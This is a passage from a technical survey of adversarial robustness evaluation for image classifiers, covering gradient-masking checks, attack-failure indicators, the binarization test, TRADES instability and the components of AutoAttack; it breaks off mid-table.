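The first item on the checklist is a warning not to follow the checklist mindlessly. Carlini and colleagues call the items "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some worthless defenses to satisfy every item, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, does not satisfy them all.

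Researchers had meanwhile begun to use a shorter list as a certificate. Athalye and colleagues had described five signs of masked gradients in 2018:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- Attacks with an unlimited budget don't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't bring more success.

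The rounding example shows the last three. PGD fails there at any budget, yet 16 of the 289 permitted whole-number pictures get a negative score and so count as dogs. Fifty random tries would hit one of them about 94% of the time. (With 3,072 values instead of two, random search is a much weaker test.)

Athalye and colleagues warned that the signs might not cover every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that nevertheless argued that a defense showing none of the signs does not depend on masking. Their counterexample is Parametric Noise Injection, a defense that adds random noise to a network's weights or internal signals and learns the noise's strength during training.

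They applied it to adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and compared each with the same network without noise. In one test on 100 of the ImageNet classes, at a budget of 4/255, the plain network kept 50.9% accuracy under ten-step PGD and the noisy one kept 60.6%. But when the attack averaged its gradients over 25 draws of the noise, as in EOT, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the plain network. In all sixteen variants they tested against PGD, the noise likewise appeared to help but made the network slightly less robust.

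A defense like this probably doesn't trigger the five signs because its gradients are noisy but still somewhat useful. Each PGD step moves in roughly the right direction, so the attack improves with more steps or a larger budget. The signs are better at exposing an attack that has broken down than one that is only weaker than it should be.

The counterexample has two limits. Popovic and colleagues relied on the defense's paper for the claim that the defense passes the five tests, rather than running the tests themselves. Their counterexample also refutes only the five-sign shortcut, not the 2019 checklist, which already includes averaging over randomness. They recommend adding EOT to the test but caution that even this may miss some cases.

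### How widely researchers follow the checklist

There is little evidence on this. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defenses in 2020 and found that the inventors of nearly all of them had tried an adaptive attack, compared with almost none in the 2017 study. The inventors of all thirteen had also released their code or supplied it on request. This is a large change in three years, although the samples are small and Tramèr and colleagues chose theirs to illustrate different ideas. Stronger attacks still defeated all thirteen defenses, so the original results were not reliable.

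Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022) are more pessimistic in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, writing that researchers have mostly neglected the guidelines because they are hard to apply. However, their evidence is the same thirteen defenses, at least one of which is older than the guide. Both accounts can be true if most researchers now run some adaptive attack but fewer check whether it worked.

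Recent defense papers run such checks but don't always interpret them the same way. *MemLoss* (2025) increased the number of PGD steps and restarts and concluded that its attack had reached full strength. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) ran a similar test on a randomized defense and found that accuracy kept falling as the iterations increased. The paper considers this a good result because stronger attacks continue to find new adversarial examples. By the 2019 guide's standard, however, it indicates that the attack has not converged and the reported accuracy is still too high.

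The same paper passed another check and failed a third. A black-box attack left 81.81% accuracy and a gradient-based ensemble left 76.63%, as expected, because attacks that use gradients should be stronger. But under the ℓ∞ budget, PGD examples computed on a different network lowered accuracy more than the ensemble did. The paper reports this and acknowledges that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the accuracy it measured.

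*DRIFT* (2025) found that the gradients were neither tiny nor huge, and that the slope they predict in random directions closely matched the actual change in the loss over a short distance. The paper presents this as evidence against masking. These checks rule out shattered and vanishing gradients, but not the kind of masking that comes from one-step adversarial training, where the gradient gives the local slope accurately but points in a direction that doesn't help the attack.

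*Keep It Real* used a simpler, more direct test. It replaced the gradient of the Hyperprior defense with random noise and attacked again. The defense did about as well as before, so its real gradient had been no more useful to the attacker than noise.

### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor and colleagues wanted checks that a program can run. They looked at what can go wrong at each step of a gradient attack and defined six indicators, each of which is either 0 or 1 for a given image.

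| Indicator | It equals 1 when | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EOT |
| Silent success | The attack came across an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimization | The last ten steps still brought 1% or more of the total progress | More steps or larger ones |
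| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the defended one | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change | A different loss |

Two of them need a calculation. For unstable predictions, the program draws 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 from the image and compares their losses L₁ to L₁₀₀ with the loss L₀ at the image itself:

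$$V(x) = \min\Big(\frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} \Big|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\; 1\Big)$$

For incomplete optimization, it records the best loss that the attack has reached by each step i, written L̂⁽ⁱ⁾, and computes the share of the progress that came at the end of an attack with n steps:

$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}$$

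The order of the checks saves computation. The evaluator computes the first two indicators on about ten images before attacking, because running an attack without usable gradients wastes time. After fixing any problems, the evaluator runs the attack on every image and checks the next three indicators. If none of them equals 1 and the attack still fails, the evaluator runs the unconstrained attack, again on about ten images.

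Silent success, in which an attack finds an adversarial example but doesn't return it, was common. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most popular attack libraries returned the last point of the search even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. Anyone using the default behavior of these libraries could have discarded successful attacks.

They tried the method on seven defenses, with 100 test images each. At least one indicator equaled 1 in every original evaluation, and after the fixes, accuracies of 32% to 95% fell to between 0% and 9%. One defense, which trains several networks to make different mistakes, had been tested with only ten steps of PGD. With 100 steps, its accuracy fell from 48% to 0%. Another defense compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it. Its inventors had attacked the network without the compression, because compression has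 no derivative, and many of the resulting examples fooled that network but not the full defense. Using BPDA and a better loss reduced the defense's accuracy from 74% to 1%.

Most of these defenses were already known to be weak, so the experiment shows that the indicators would have caught known errors. None of the six indicators equaled 1 in two sound evaluations used for comparison, one of an ordinary network and one of an adversarially trained network.

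The results were harder to interpret for six well-regarded defenses, five of which Pintor and colleagues took from RobustBench. With two strong versions of PGD, the unconstrained attack failed on two to five images out of ten for five of these models, and on all ten for the sixth. They call all six evaluations unreliable, but they did not follow up with an attack that lowers the accuracies, so this experiment doesn't show whether the models are weaker than they seem or the indicator is too sensitive. RobustBench has since added a cruder warning flag for models on which a black-box attack beats the gradient-based ones.

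A person still has to make the two hardest fixes, which are building an attack on the whole defense and finding a better loss function. As with software tests, passing these tests rules out only the known bugs in an attack.

### The binarization test

The indicators detect signs of failure while an attack runs. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) instead tests whether the attack can solve a problem with a known solution. The 2019 checklist had similarly suggested trying newly invented attacks on models built to be weak. The 2022 test uses a weak model built from the defense itself, so that whatever hinders the attack on the real model also hinders it in the test.

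Most image classifiers consist of many layers that turn an image into a list of features, followed by a last layer that turns the features into class scores. The test keeps the first part and replaces only the last layer. For each test image, it goes as follows:

1. Draw random altered versions of the image. Some lie well inside the budget, and others lie exactly at its edge.
2. Compute the features of all these versions with the unchanged layers of the defended model.
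3. Train a new last layer to tell the inner versions from the edge versions. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the resulting two-class model, starting from the unaltered image.

The unaltered image belongs to the inner class. Every edge version is within the budget and belongs to the other class, so each one is an adversarial example. An attack that finds none is too weak. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues require at least 0.95. They also try about as many random changes as the attack makes queries. If the random changes do nearly as well as the attack, the test was too easy to be informative.

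Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen defenses from peer-reviewed papers. Eleven of the original evaluations failed it. Stronger attacks had already broken nine of these eleven defenses, and the test led the team to break the other two.

One of the two, a form of adversarial training by Sarkar and colleagues, had a test score of 0.04, meaning that in 96% of cases the attack missed an adversarial example that was certain to exist. Because of a programming error, the evaluators had not frozen some layers that adjust to the images they are processing, so the model changed during the attack. Freezing the layers and raising the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 brought the score to 1.0. The defense's robust accuracy dropped from 60.15% to 1% or less.

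The second defense relied on a detector, so the test needs two versions. The regular version plants examples that the detector accepts. If the detector rarely rejects anything, an attack that ignores it might pass this version by luck. The inverted version therefore plants examples that the detector rejects, and the attack must find those. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 because it ignored the detector. An attack designed to fool both the classifier and the detector scored 0.99 and cut the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

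The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack code worked, but the evaluators had set it to move images away from the class the model predicted instead of the correct class. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected its prediction. The test missed this mistake because its two-class model always classifies the unaltered image correctly. In the other evaluation, random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the problem harder.

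Setting the test's difficulty takes the most judgment, because a very hard test can fail a good attack and an easy one passes every attack. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with the hardest version and relaxing it until the attack succeeds almost every time, then comparing the result with random guessing. They compared three attacks on one defense, which left accuracies of 32.32%, 8.16% and 0.71%. As the test got harder, the scores of the two weaker attacks fell, while the strongest attack's score stayed at 1.0. The score therefore seems to track how good an attack is, at least in this case.

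Four of the stronger attacks that had broken these defenses also failed the test. An attack can be good enough to refute a claim and still overestimate the robustness that remains. The test needs changes for models that don't end in a simple last layer, and there may be no workable version for some designs.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) later applied the binarization test to a new defense that combines predictions from noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. The defense's inventors had tested it with AutoAttack and had shown that changes computed to make the model classify an image as a cat looked like a cat, which is typical of robust models. Their evaluation scored only 60% on the binarization test. A better attack then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%, so neither the AutoAttack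 result nor the cat-like changes had been good evidence of robustness.

The first version of this re-evaluation had a bug. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the allowed change from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times larger than allowed. Stanislav Fort, an inventor of the defense, found the error. None of the tests above would have caught it, because they are designed to detect attacks that are too weak. The corrected version saves the altered images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and the original defense.

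### Masking in ordinary adversarial training

Adversarial training had come through the re-evaluations of 2018 well, and researchers tend to trust it for that reason. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that a popular version of it can produce masked gradients by chance. TRADES trains a network on two goals at once:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x),\, f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

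CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. KL measures how far the model's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original, and β sets how much this second term counts. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and changed nothing between runs except the random seed. Some runs went as expected and others did not:

| Accuracy | Regular run | Unstable run |
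|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 53.6% | 55.9% |
| PGD with ten steps | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 24.3% | 12.2% |
| AutoAttack | 20.3% | 10.4% |

A developer who looked only at the PGD results would choose the unstable network, which is about half as robust as the other. The black-box attack reveals this weakness, as expected from the 2019 checklist.

Li and colleagues counted a run as unstable if the model's accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher under PGD than under the black-box attack. At a learning rate of 0.1 and β = 3, all ten runs were unstable with a batch size of 128, seven of ten with 256, and none with 512. Raising β to 6 almost eliminated the problem, and lowering it to 1 made every run unstable. The problem can therefore occur with fairly ordinary settings.

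Their explanation is that TRADES rewards a network for giving similar outputs on the original and altered images, which the network can achieve either by becoming robust or by making the training attack fail. When a run became unstable, accuracy on attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on unaltered ones, which is very unlikely when an attack works. Some networks later recovered without intervention.

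To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used a measure called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For the point xᵏ that an attack has reached after k steps, it is

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x^k) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \big\langle x + \delta - x^k,\; \nabla_x L(x^k) \big\rangle$$

FOSC is how much further the loss could rise within the budget if its current slope stayed the same. A value near zero means the attack can gain almost nothing more by following its current gradient. In the two-pixel cat example without rounding, PGD's first step leads to (105, 155), where the gradient is (+0.036, −0.024). The first pixel can still go up by 3 and the second down by 13, so FOSC is about 0.42. At (108, 142), the worst picture, both pixels have reached the budget's limit in the gradient's direction, so FOSC is zero.

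In the unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply because the attack was repeatedly diverted and never converged. Li and colleagues propose adding random noise to the training images whenever FOSC exceeds a threshold. However, FOSC doesn't detect every failed attack. In the rounding example, the gradient is zero, so FOSC is also zero even though the attack has achieved nothing. An evaluator would need to check for zero gradients separately, as Pintor and colleagues do.

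*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) builds FOSC into a program that screens models before running compute-intensive attacks, and reports that the program was right about masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. This figure reflects only false alarms, not the cases of masking that the program missed, which matter more to someone relying on a clean result.

Other measures of an attack's path are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues also tracked whether the gradient keeps a similar direction from step to step, and treated low agreement as a sign of masking. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, found a counterexample. He trained two small networks on pictures of clothing, one with adversarial examples at a budget of 0.1 and one at 0.2. At the start of the attack, the agreement between successive gradients averaged 0.76 for the first network and 0.20 for the second (1 means identical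 directions). Yet at a budget of 0.2, the second network kept 68.2% accuracy and the first 8.4%.

Durgule also reports that the loss rose in almost the same way for both networks during the attack, and concludes that loss curves can fail to show large differences in robustness. This argument is weak because he recorded the curves at a budget of 0.1, where the networks have similar robust accuracies (73.0% and 75.3%) and one would expect similar curves.

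## AutoAttack step by step

An evaluator who follows the 2019 guide still has to choose a step size, a loss and a number of steps, and a poor choice makes the defense look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that researchers who tried to follow the guide could still publish unreliable numbers. They blamed the lack of a procedure that works without tuning for each new defense, so in 2020 they built one, called AutoAttack. It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so its result should not depend on who runs it.

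Two of the four attacks are versions of PGD modified to fix two faults, its constant step size and its usual reliance on the cross-entropy loss. The other two, FAB and Square Attack, work on different principles. Croce and Hein included them because most papers had relied only on PGD or weaker related attacks.

### A step size that adjusts itself

No single step size suits every model. On a CIFAR-10 network by Mustafa and colleagues (2019), PGD left 17.04% accuracy with steps of a tenth of the budget, but only 4.39% with steps of twice the budget. On a network by Chan and colleagues (2020), the small steps left 1.89% and the large ones 9.67%. An evaluator who used either setting for both models would have overestimated the robustness of one of them.

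More iterations don't make up for a bad step size. In tests by Croce and Hein, PGD's loss leveled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did no better in the end. Doubling the number of iterations, the 2019 guide's main test of convergence, can therefore leave the result unchanged even when another step size would find more adversarial examples.

Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with large steps and shortens them when progress slows. With η as the current step size, iteration k computes

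$$z^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{k}))\big)$$

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^{k} + 0.75\,(z^{k+1} - x^{k}) + 0.25\,(x^{k} - x^{k-1})\big)$$

The first line is an ordinary PGD step. The second moves three quarters of the way to the new point and adds a quarter of the previous move. This momentum term keeps some of the earlier direction while the steps are large. The initial step size is 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one end of its permitted range to the other.

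The attack considers shortening its steps only at fixed checkpoints. As fractions of the total number of iterations, these are p₀ = 0, p₁ = 0.22 and then

$$p_{j+1} = p_j + \max\big(p_j - p_{j-1} - 0.03,\; 0.06\big)$$

The first stretch takes up 22% of the iterations. Each later one is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations the stretches last 22, 19, 16, 13, 10, 7, 6 and 6 iterations, which puts the checkpoints at 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99.

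At a checkpoint, Auto-PGD halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Between iterations 22 and 41, that means 14 or fewer of the 19 steps.
- The attack kept its step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not risen since.

The second condition detects cycling. A cycling attack can raise the loss on most steps but lower it on the others, and never exceed the highest loss it has already reached.

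After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best point it has found, because small steps search only a small area and that area should surround the best point. At a budget of 8/255, the steps begin at 16/255. If the attack halves them at all eight checkpoints, they end at a sixteenth of 1/255. The evaluator chooses only the number of iterations, and the schedule adjusts to that number.

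Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD (three step sizes, each with and without momentum) on 43 models with ℓ∞ budgets. Using the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average gain was modest, with the best fixed setting leaving 54.84% accuracy and Auto-PGD 54.00%. Most of the exceptions were models on which the extreme step of 2ε worked best. On a defense by Zhang and Wang (2019), for example, PGD with that step left 57.31% accuracy and Auto-PGD 62.03%. Croce and Hein suspect that such models have misleading gradients, and that huge steps help because they make the attack more like a random search. The full ensemble left only 36.64% accuracy on this defense, so both PGD and Auto-PGD had greatly overestimated its robustness.

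### A loss that ignores the scale of the scores

Defensive distillation stopped PGD by multiplying the model's scores until the cross-entropy gradient vanished. The second change that Croce and Hein made was a loss that such a multiplication cannot affect. Let c be the score of the correct class, r the highest score of any wrong class, and s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on all the scores from highest to lowest. The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss is

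$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

The numerator is the negative of the correct class's lead in score (or "logit") over the highest-scoring other class. Adding a constant to every score leaves both differences unchanged, and multiplying every score by a positive constant leaves their ratio unchanged. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the model is right and positive when it is wrong.

Suppose a model gives four classes the scores 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the first class is correct. The DLR loss is (3 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. The table compares it with the cross-entropy loss and with the numerator alone, which is a simpler margin loss that Carlini and Wagner used earlier.

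| Quantity | Scores (5, 3, 1, 0) | Scores (5000, 3000, 1000, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.862 | 1 after rounding |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.149 | 0 |
| Factor 1 − p in the cross-entropy gradient | 0.138 | about 10⁻⁸⁶⁹, rounded to 0 |
| Margin loss | −2 | −2000 |
| DLR loss | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The margin loss keeps a usable gradient here, but it still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. In the comparison on real models, attacks with the margin loss left accuracy up to 21 percentage points higher than attacks with DLR, and never more than 5 points lower.

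A CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues (2019) shows how much the choice of loss can matter. It classified 81.30% of unaltered images correctly. At a budget of 0.031, it still classified 79.67% correctly under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, so it looked almost perfectly robust. The whole ensemble reduced its accuracy to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had reported 43.17%, so they had evidently not relied on the attack that failed. Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient was exactly zero. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss was enough to make ordinary PGD much more effective.

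AutoAttack uses DLR in a targeted form, which steers the image toward one chosen wrong class. If q is that class's score, the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}_{\text{target}} = \frac{q - c}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

The denominator has to change because of targets like the third class in the example. With the old denominator, the loss for that target would be (1 − 5)/(5 − 1) = −1. It would stay at −1 as long as the order of the scores did not change, so its gradient would be zero. With the new denominator, the loss is −4/4.5, or about −0.89, and it changes with the scores. The new formula needs at least four classes, so it does not work on the cat-and-dog model.

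The targeted attack runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, which are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10. The target only guides the search, and any misclassification counts as success. Outside MNIST, the targeted attack gave lower accuracy than the untargeted one on 35 of 36 models. On a defense by Kim and Wang (2020), accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Part of this advantage may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five.

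### FAB and the smallest change

PGD searches for an adversarial example within a given budget. The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which Croce and Hein (2019) introduced in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, instead searches for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input. To do this, it looks for the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the correct class and another class have equal scores.

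The boundary of a neural network is curved, but FAB treats it as flat near the current image. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the estimated distance to the boundary with class l is then

$$d_l(x) = \frac{|z_l(x) - z_y(x)|}{\|\nabla z_l(x) - \nabla z_y(x)\|_1}$$

Here z is a class's score and y is the correct class. The numerator is the gap between the two scores, and the denominator is how fast the gap can close if every pixel value moves in the direction that shrinks it. This rate is the sum of the absolute slopes for ℓ∞ and their Euclidean length for ℓ2. Multiplying all scores by a constant multiplies both the gap and the slopes, so FAB, like DLR, is unaffected by their scale. FAB also has no step size to choose.

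Each iteration works as follows:

1. Find the class whose estimated boundary is nearest.
2. Find the closest point on that flat boundary to the current image, and the closest point to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, or slightly past it. The second point pulls the search back toward the original.
4. If the model now gets the image wrong, record the size of the change, go 10% of the way back to the original, and continue from there.

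The table gives the method's first four iterations on the two-pixel example, without the rounding. The weight on the second point is at most 0.1, and there is no overshoot. Here m is the model's score for cat minus its score for dog. Its slopes at the original picture are −0.8 and −0.3, so the first estimate of the distance is 5/(0.8 + 0.3), or about 4.5.

| Iteration | Picture | Score m | Answer | Largest change |
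|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (104.5, 154.5) | 2.1 | cat | 4.5 |
| 2 | (108.4, 149.8) | −1.8 | dog | 8.4 |
| 3 | (106.4, 150.2) | −0.05 | dog | 6.4 |
| 4 | (106.1, 149.4) | −0.02 | dog | 6.1 |

The first estimate was wrong because the boundary is curved. The smallest change that works is exactly 5, at (105, 145), and further iterations approach it. One run can test many budgets. After four iterations, the evaluator knows that the picture is not robust at a budget of 8 or 7, though the attack hasn't yet found the adversarial examples that exist at 6. PGD would need a separate run for each budget.

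Each iteration of FAB takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, while Auto-PGD takes one of each. The original version of FAB also needs the gradient of every class's score, which takes too much memory and time with ImageNet's thousand classes. AutoAttack therefore uses a targeted version that considers only the boundary with one chosen class, and runs it for the same number of target classes as DLR.

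### Square Attack and random search

Unlike the first three attacks in the ensemble, Square Attack doesn't need gradients, so gradient masking cannot interfere with it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) bases the attack on random search, a method from the 1960s that tries a random change and keeps it only if it helps.

For an ℓ∞ budget, the attack first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers every color value by the full ε. At each iteration it picks a square at a random position and, for each of the three colors, sets the whole square to ε above or ε below the original values. It keeps the square if the correct class's lead shrinks and discards it otherwise. It stops as soon as the model gives a wrong answer.

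Using the full ε everywhere reduces the number of queries because successful ℓ∞ changes usually lie at the corners of the permitted region, where every value has changed by the maximum amount. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose squares because image networks process small neighboring patches together and are particularly sensitive to a uniform shift within a patch. The ℓ2 version can't change each value independently, so it removes the change from one randomly chosen window and uses that part of the budget in another.

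The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, much as Auto-PGD's steps do. In AutoAttack, they initially cover 80% of the image, and their area halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 image, their sides shrink from 29 pixels to 4.

This kind of search succeeds almost at once on the rounded cat-and-dog model, where PGD never leaves its starting point. The permitted region has only four corners, and one of them, (108, 142), rounds to (110, 140), which scores −10 and is clearly classified as a dog. The permitted region around a real image has far more corners, so Square Attack usually finds fewer adversarial examples than the gradient attacks on ordinary adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. But on all nine MNIST models that Croce and Hein tested, no other component of AutoAttack did better than Square Attack.

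### One success is enough

The settings are the same for every model. The last column below gives the number of forward and backward passes through the network for an image on which every attack fails.

| Component | Runs | Iterations per run | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 1 | 100 | 200 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 9 | 100 | 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 9 | 100 | 2,700 |
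| Square Attack | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

AutoAttack follows the 2019 guide's worst-case rule and counts an image as broken if any component succeeds. Suppose the four attacks have these results on five images:

| Image | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | broken | broken | broken | survives | broken |
| 2 | survives | broken | broken | survives | broken |
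| 3 | survives | survives | survives | broken | broken |
| 4 | survives | survives | broken | survives | broken |
| 5 | survives | survives | survives | survives | survives |
| Accuracy left | 80% | 60% | 40% | 80% | 20% |

The average of the four accuracies is 65%, and the best single attack leaves 40%, but robust accuracy is at most 20%. Averaging would also let an evaluator raise the score by adding useless attacks. Under the worst-case rule, an extra attack can only lower the estimate or leave it unchanged.

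On most real models, the full ensemble lowers robust accuracy by only a few tenths of a percentage point more than its strongest component alone. The gain was larger on a defense by Wang and Zhang (2019), where the best single attack left 31.19% robust accuracy and the ensemble left 29.35%. Diversity helps mainly because the components fail on different models. The next table shows each component's worst failure, measured against the best single attack on the same model.

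| Component | Accuracy it left | Accuracy the best attack left | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 |
| Auto-PGD with targeted DLR | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 |
| Targeted FAB | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | 88.55% | 0.01% | 88.5 |

Croce and Hein report a worst case of 70 points for Square Attack, but their results for models with less common budgets include the larger failure shown here. Targeted DLR is clearly the most reliable of the four components, and an evaluator who could run only one should choose it, although its estimate of robust accuracy can still be almost 12 points too high.

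That case, a network by Xiao and colleagues (2020) whose output jumps abruptly as the image changes, also shows what the fixed settings can miss. FAB did not break any image that the network had classified correctly. Square Attack reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and the whole ensemble reduced it to 18.50%. When Croce and Hein gave Square Attack twice as many queries and ten restarts, it reduced accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images. AutoAttack had found that the defense was weak, but it reported more than twice the accuracy that remained after the longer search. Croce and Hein describe the ensemble as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack.

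### The version for randomized defenses

For defenses that make random choices, Croce and Hein changed the standard version as follows:

- Auto-PGD averages 20 gradients at every step, as in EOT. It uses the untargeted losses and one run of each.
- Square Attack keeps a square only if the loss improves on average over 20 passes. Because this takes longer, it tries only 1,000 squares.
- FAB drops out. It returns images that lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, where a slight random variation in the model can undo the change.

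They then classify each altered image five times, and for each original image they use the attack that fooled the model most often.

Cross-entropy was the least reliable loss on deterministic models, but it did slightly better than DLR on most of the randomized ones. On one of them, robust accuracy was 11.69% under cross-entropy and 15.88% under DLR. Cross-entropy probably does better because it keeps lowering the probability of the correct class, and a randomized model has to misclassify an image by a wide margin to misclassify it again on the next draw. Despite its shorter Square Attack, the randomized version takes more computation, with about 28,000 passes for an image that survives, compared with 9,700 in the standard version.

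### What it costs

AutoAttack runs its components in turn and stops attacking an image once one of them succeeds, so a robust model takes longer to test than a weak one. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, measured this on 30 models. AutoAttack needed about 190 passes per image when it broke every image, and 7,566 on a CIFAR-10 model that kept 77.1% accuracy under an ℓ2 budget. More than half of the passes for a surviving image go to Square Attack, which seldom changes the result for adversarially trained networks but protects against gradient masking.

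Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, estimate that AutoAttack takes about 100 times as much computation as PGD with 20 steps. This fits the measurements, since 20 steps take 40 passes and AutoAttack needs about 5,000 on a model with 51% robust accuracy. That is acceptable for a final test but too slow for generating examples during adversarial training. Gao and colleagues propose a faster attack that ranks the possible target classes and tries only the most promising ones, so the computation doesn't grow with the number of classes.

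AutoAttack's compute requirements also matter for very large test sets. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (2024) tests adversarially trained ImageNet models on a million images collected from the web, and finds a significant gap between robustness on these and on the usual test set. At 5,000 passes per image, AutoAttack would need five billion passes for each model. The paper instead uses a single improved version of PGD, whose loss compares the probabilities of the correct class and the most likely wrong class rather than their scores. The gradient of this loss can vanish on overconfident models for the same reason as that of cross-entropy, so it seems a safer choice for adversarially trained networks than for unfamiliar defenses.

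### Letting an algorithm choose the attacks

Croce and Hein chose their four attacks and the number of iterations by hand. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, automated the choice with a method called AutoAE. It starts with an empty ensemble 𝔸 and repeatedly adds the attack a and number of steps t that break the most additional images per step:

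$$(a^*, t^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,t} \; \frac{Q(\mathbb{A} \oplus (a,t)) - Q(\mathbb{A})}{t}$$

Here Q is the share of images that the ensemble breaks under the worst-case rule, and ⊕ means adding an attack to the ensemble. In a made-up case with 100 images, attack A breaks 40 in 50 steps, attack B breaks 45 in 100 steps, and attack C breaks 20 in 50 steps. AutoAE picks A first because it breaks the most images per step, 0.8. If A has already broken 35 of B's images and 8 of C's, B would add 10 images in 100 steps and C would add 12 in 50. AutoAE therefore picks C next, even though C breaks the fewest images on its own.

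Adding an attack to an ensemble never breaks more new images than adding it to a smaller ensemble contained in the first, because the larger ensemble may already break some of the same images. Liu and colleagues used this property to prove that the finished ensemble breaks at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the images that the best possible ensemble could break with the same candidate attacks and total number of steps. The guarantee applies only to the model and images used to build the ensemble, not to new defenses.

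The evidence on new defenses is experimental. Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for ℓ∞ and one for ℓ2, using two older adversarially trained networks and at most 1,000 steps, and ran both unchanged on 45 leading defenses from RobustBench. For 29 of them, the measured robust accuracy was lower than any previously known figure. But AutoAE improved on AutoAttack by less than half a percentage point in 42 of the 45 cases, and the largest gain was from 67.68% to 64.40%. The more useful result is that an automatically chosen ensemble with far fewer steps could match AutoAttack on these models. AutoAE's candidate attacks all use gradients, so it lacks the protection against gradient masking that Square Attack provides.

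Liu and colleagues also built an ensemble specifically for the top CIFAR-10 model and report that it reduced the model's accuracy to 46.3%, 20 points below AutoAttack's result. This seems more likely to be an error than a real drop, because the ensemble contains only standard attacks with 664 steps in total, and the general AutoAE ensemble, built from the same candidate attacks, left the model at 66.53%.

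Scionis and colleagues used the same greedy approach to choose among attacks that, like FAB, search for the smallest successful change. They selected the attacks using 17 models and tested the resulting ensembles on 13 others, with limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. The table compares the 12,000-pass ensemble with AutoAttack at the usual budgets.

| Norm | Models where it matched or beat AutoAttack | Average reduction in measured accuracy, in points |
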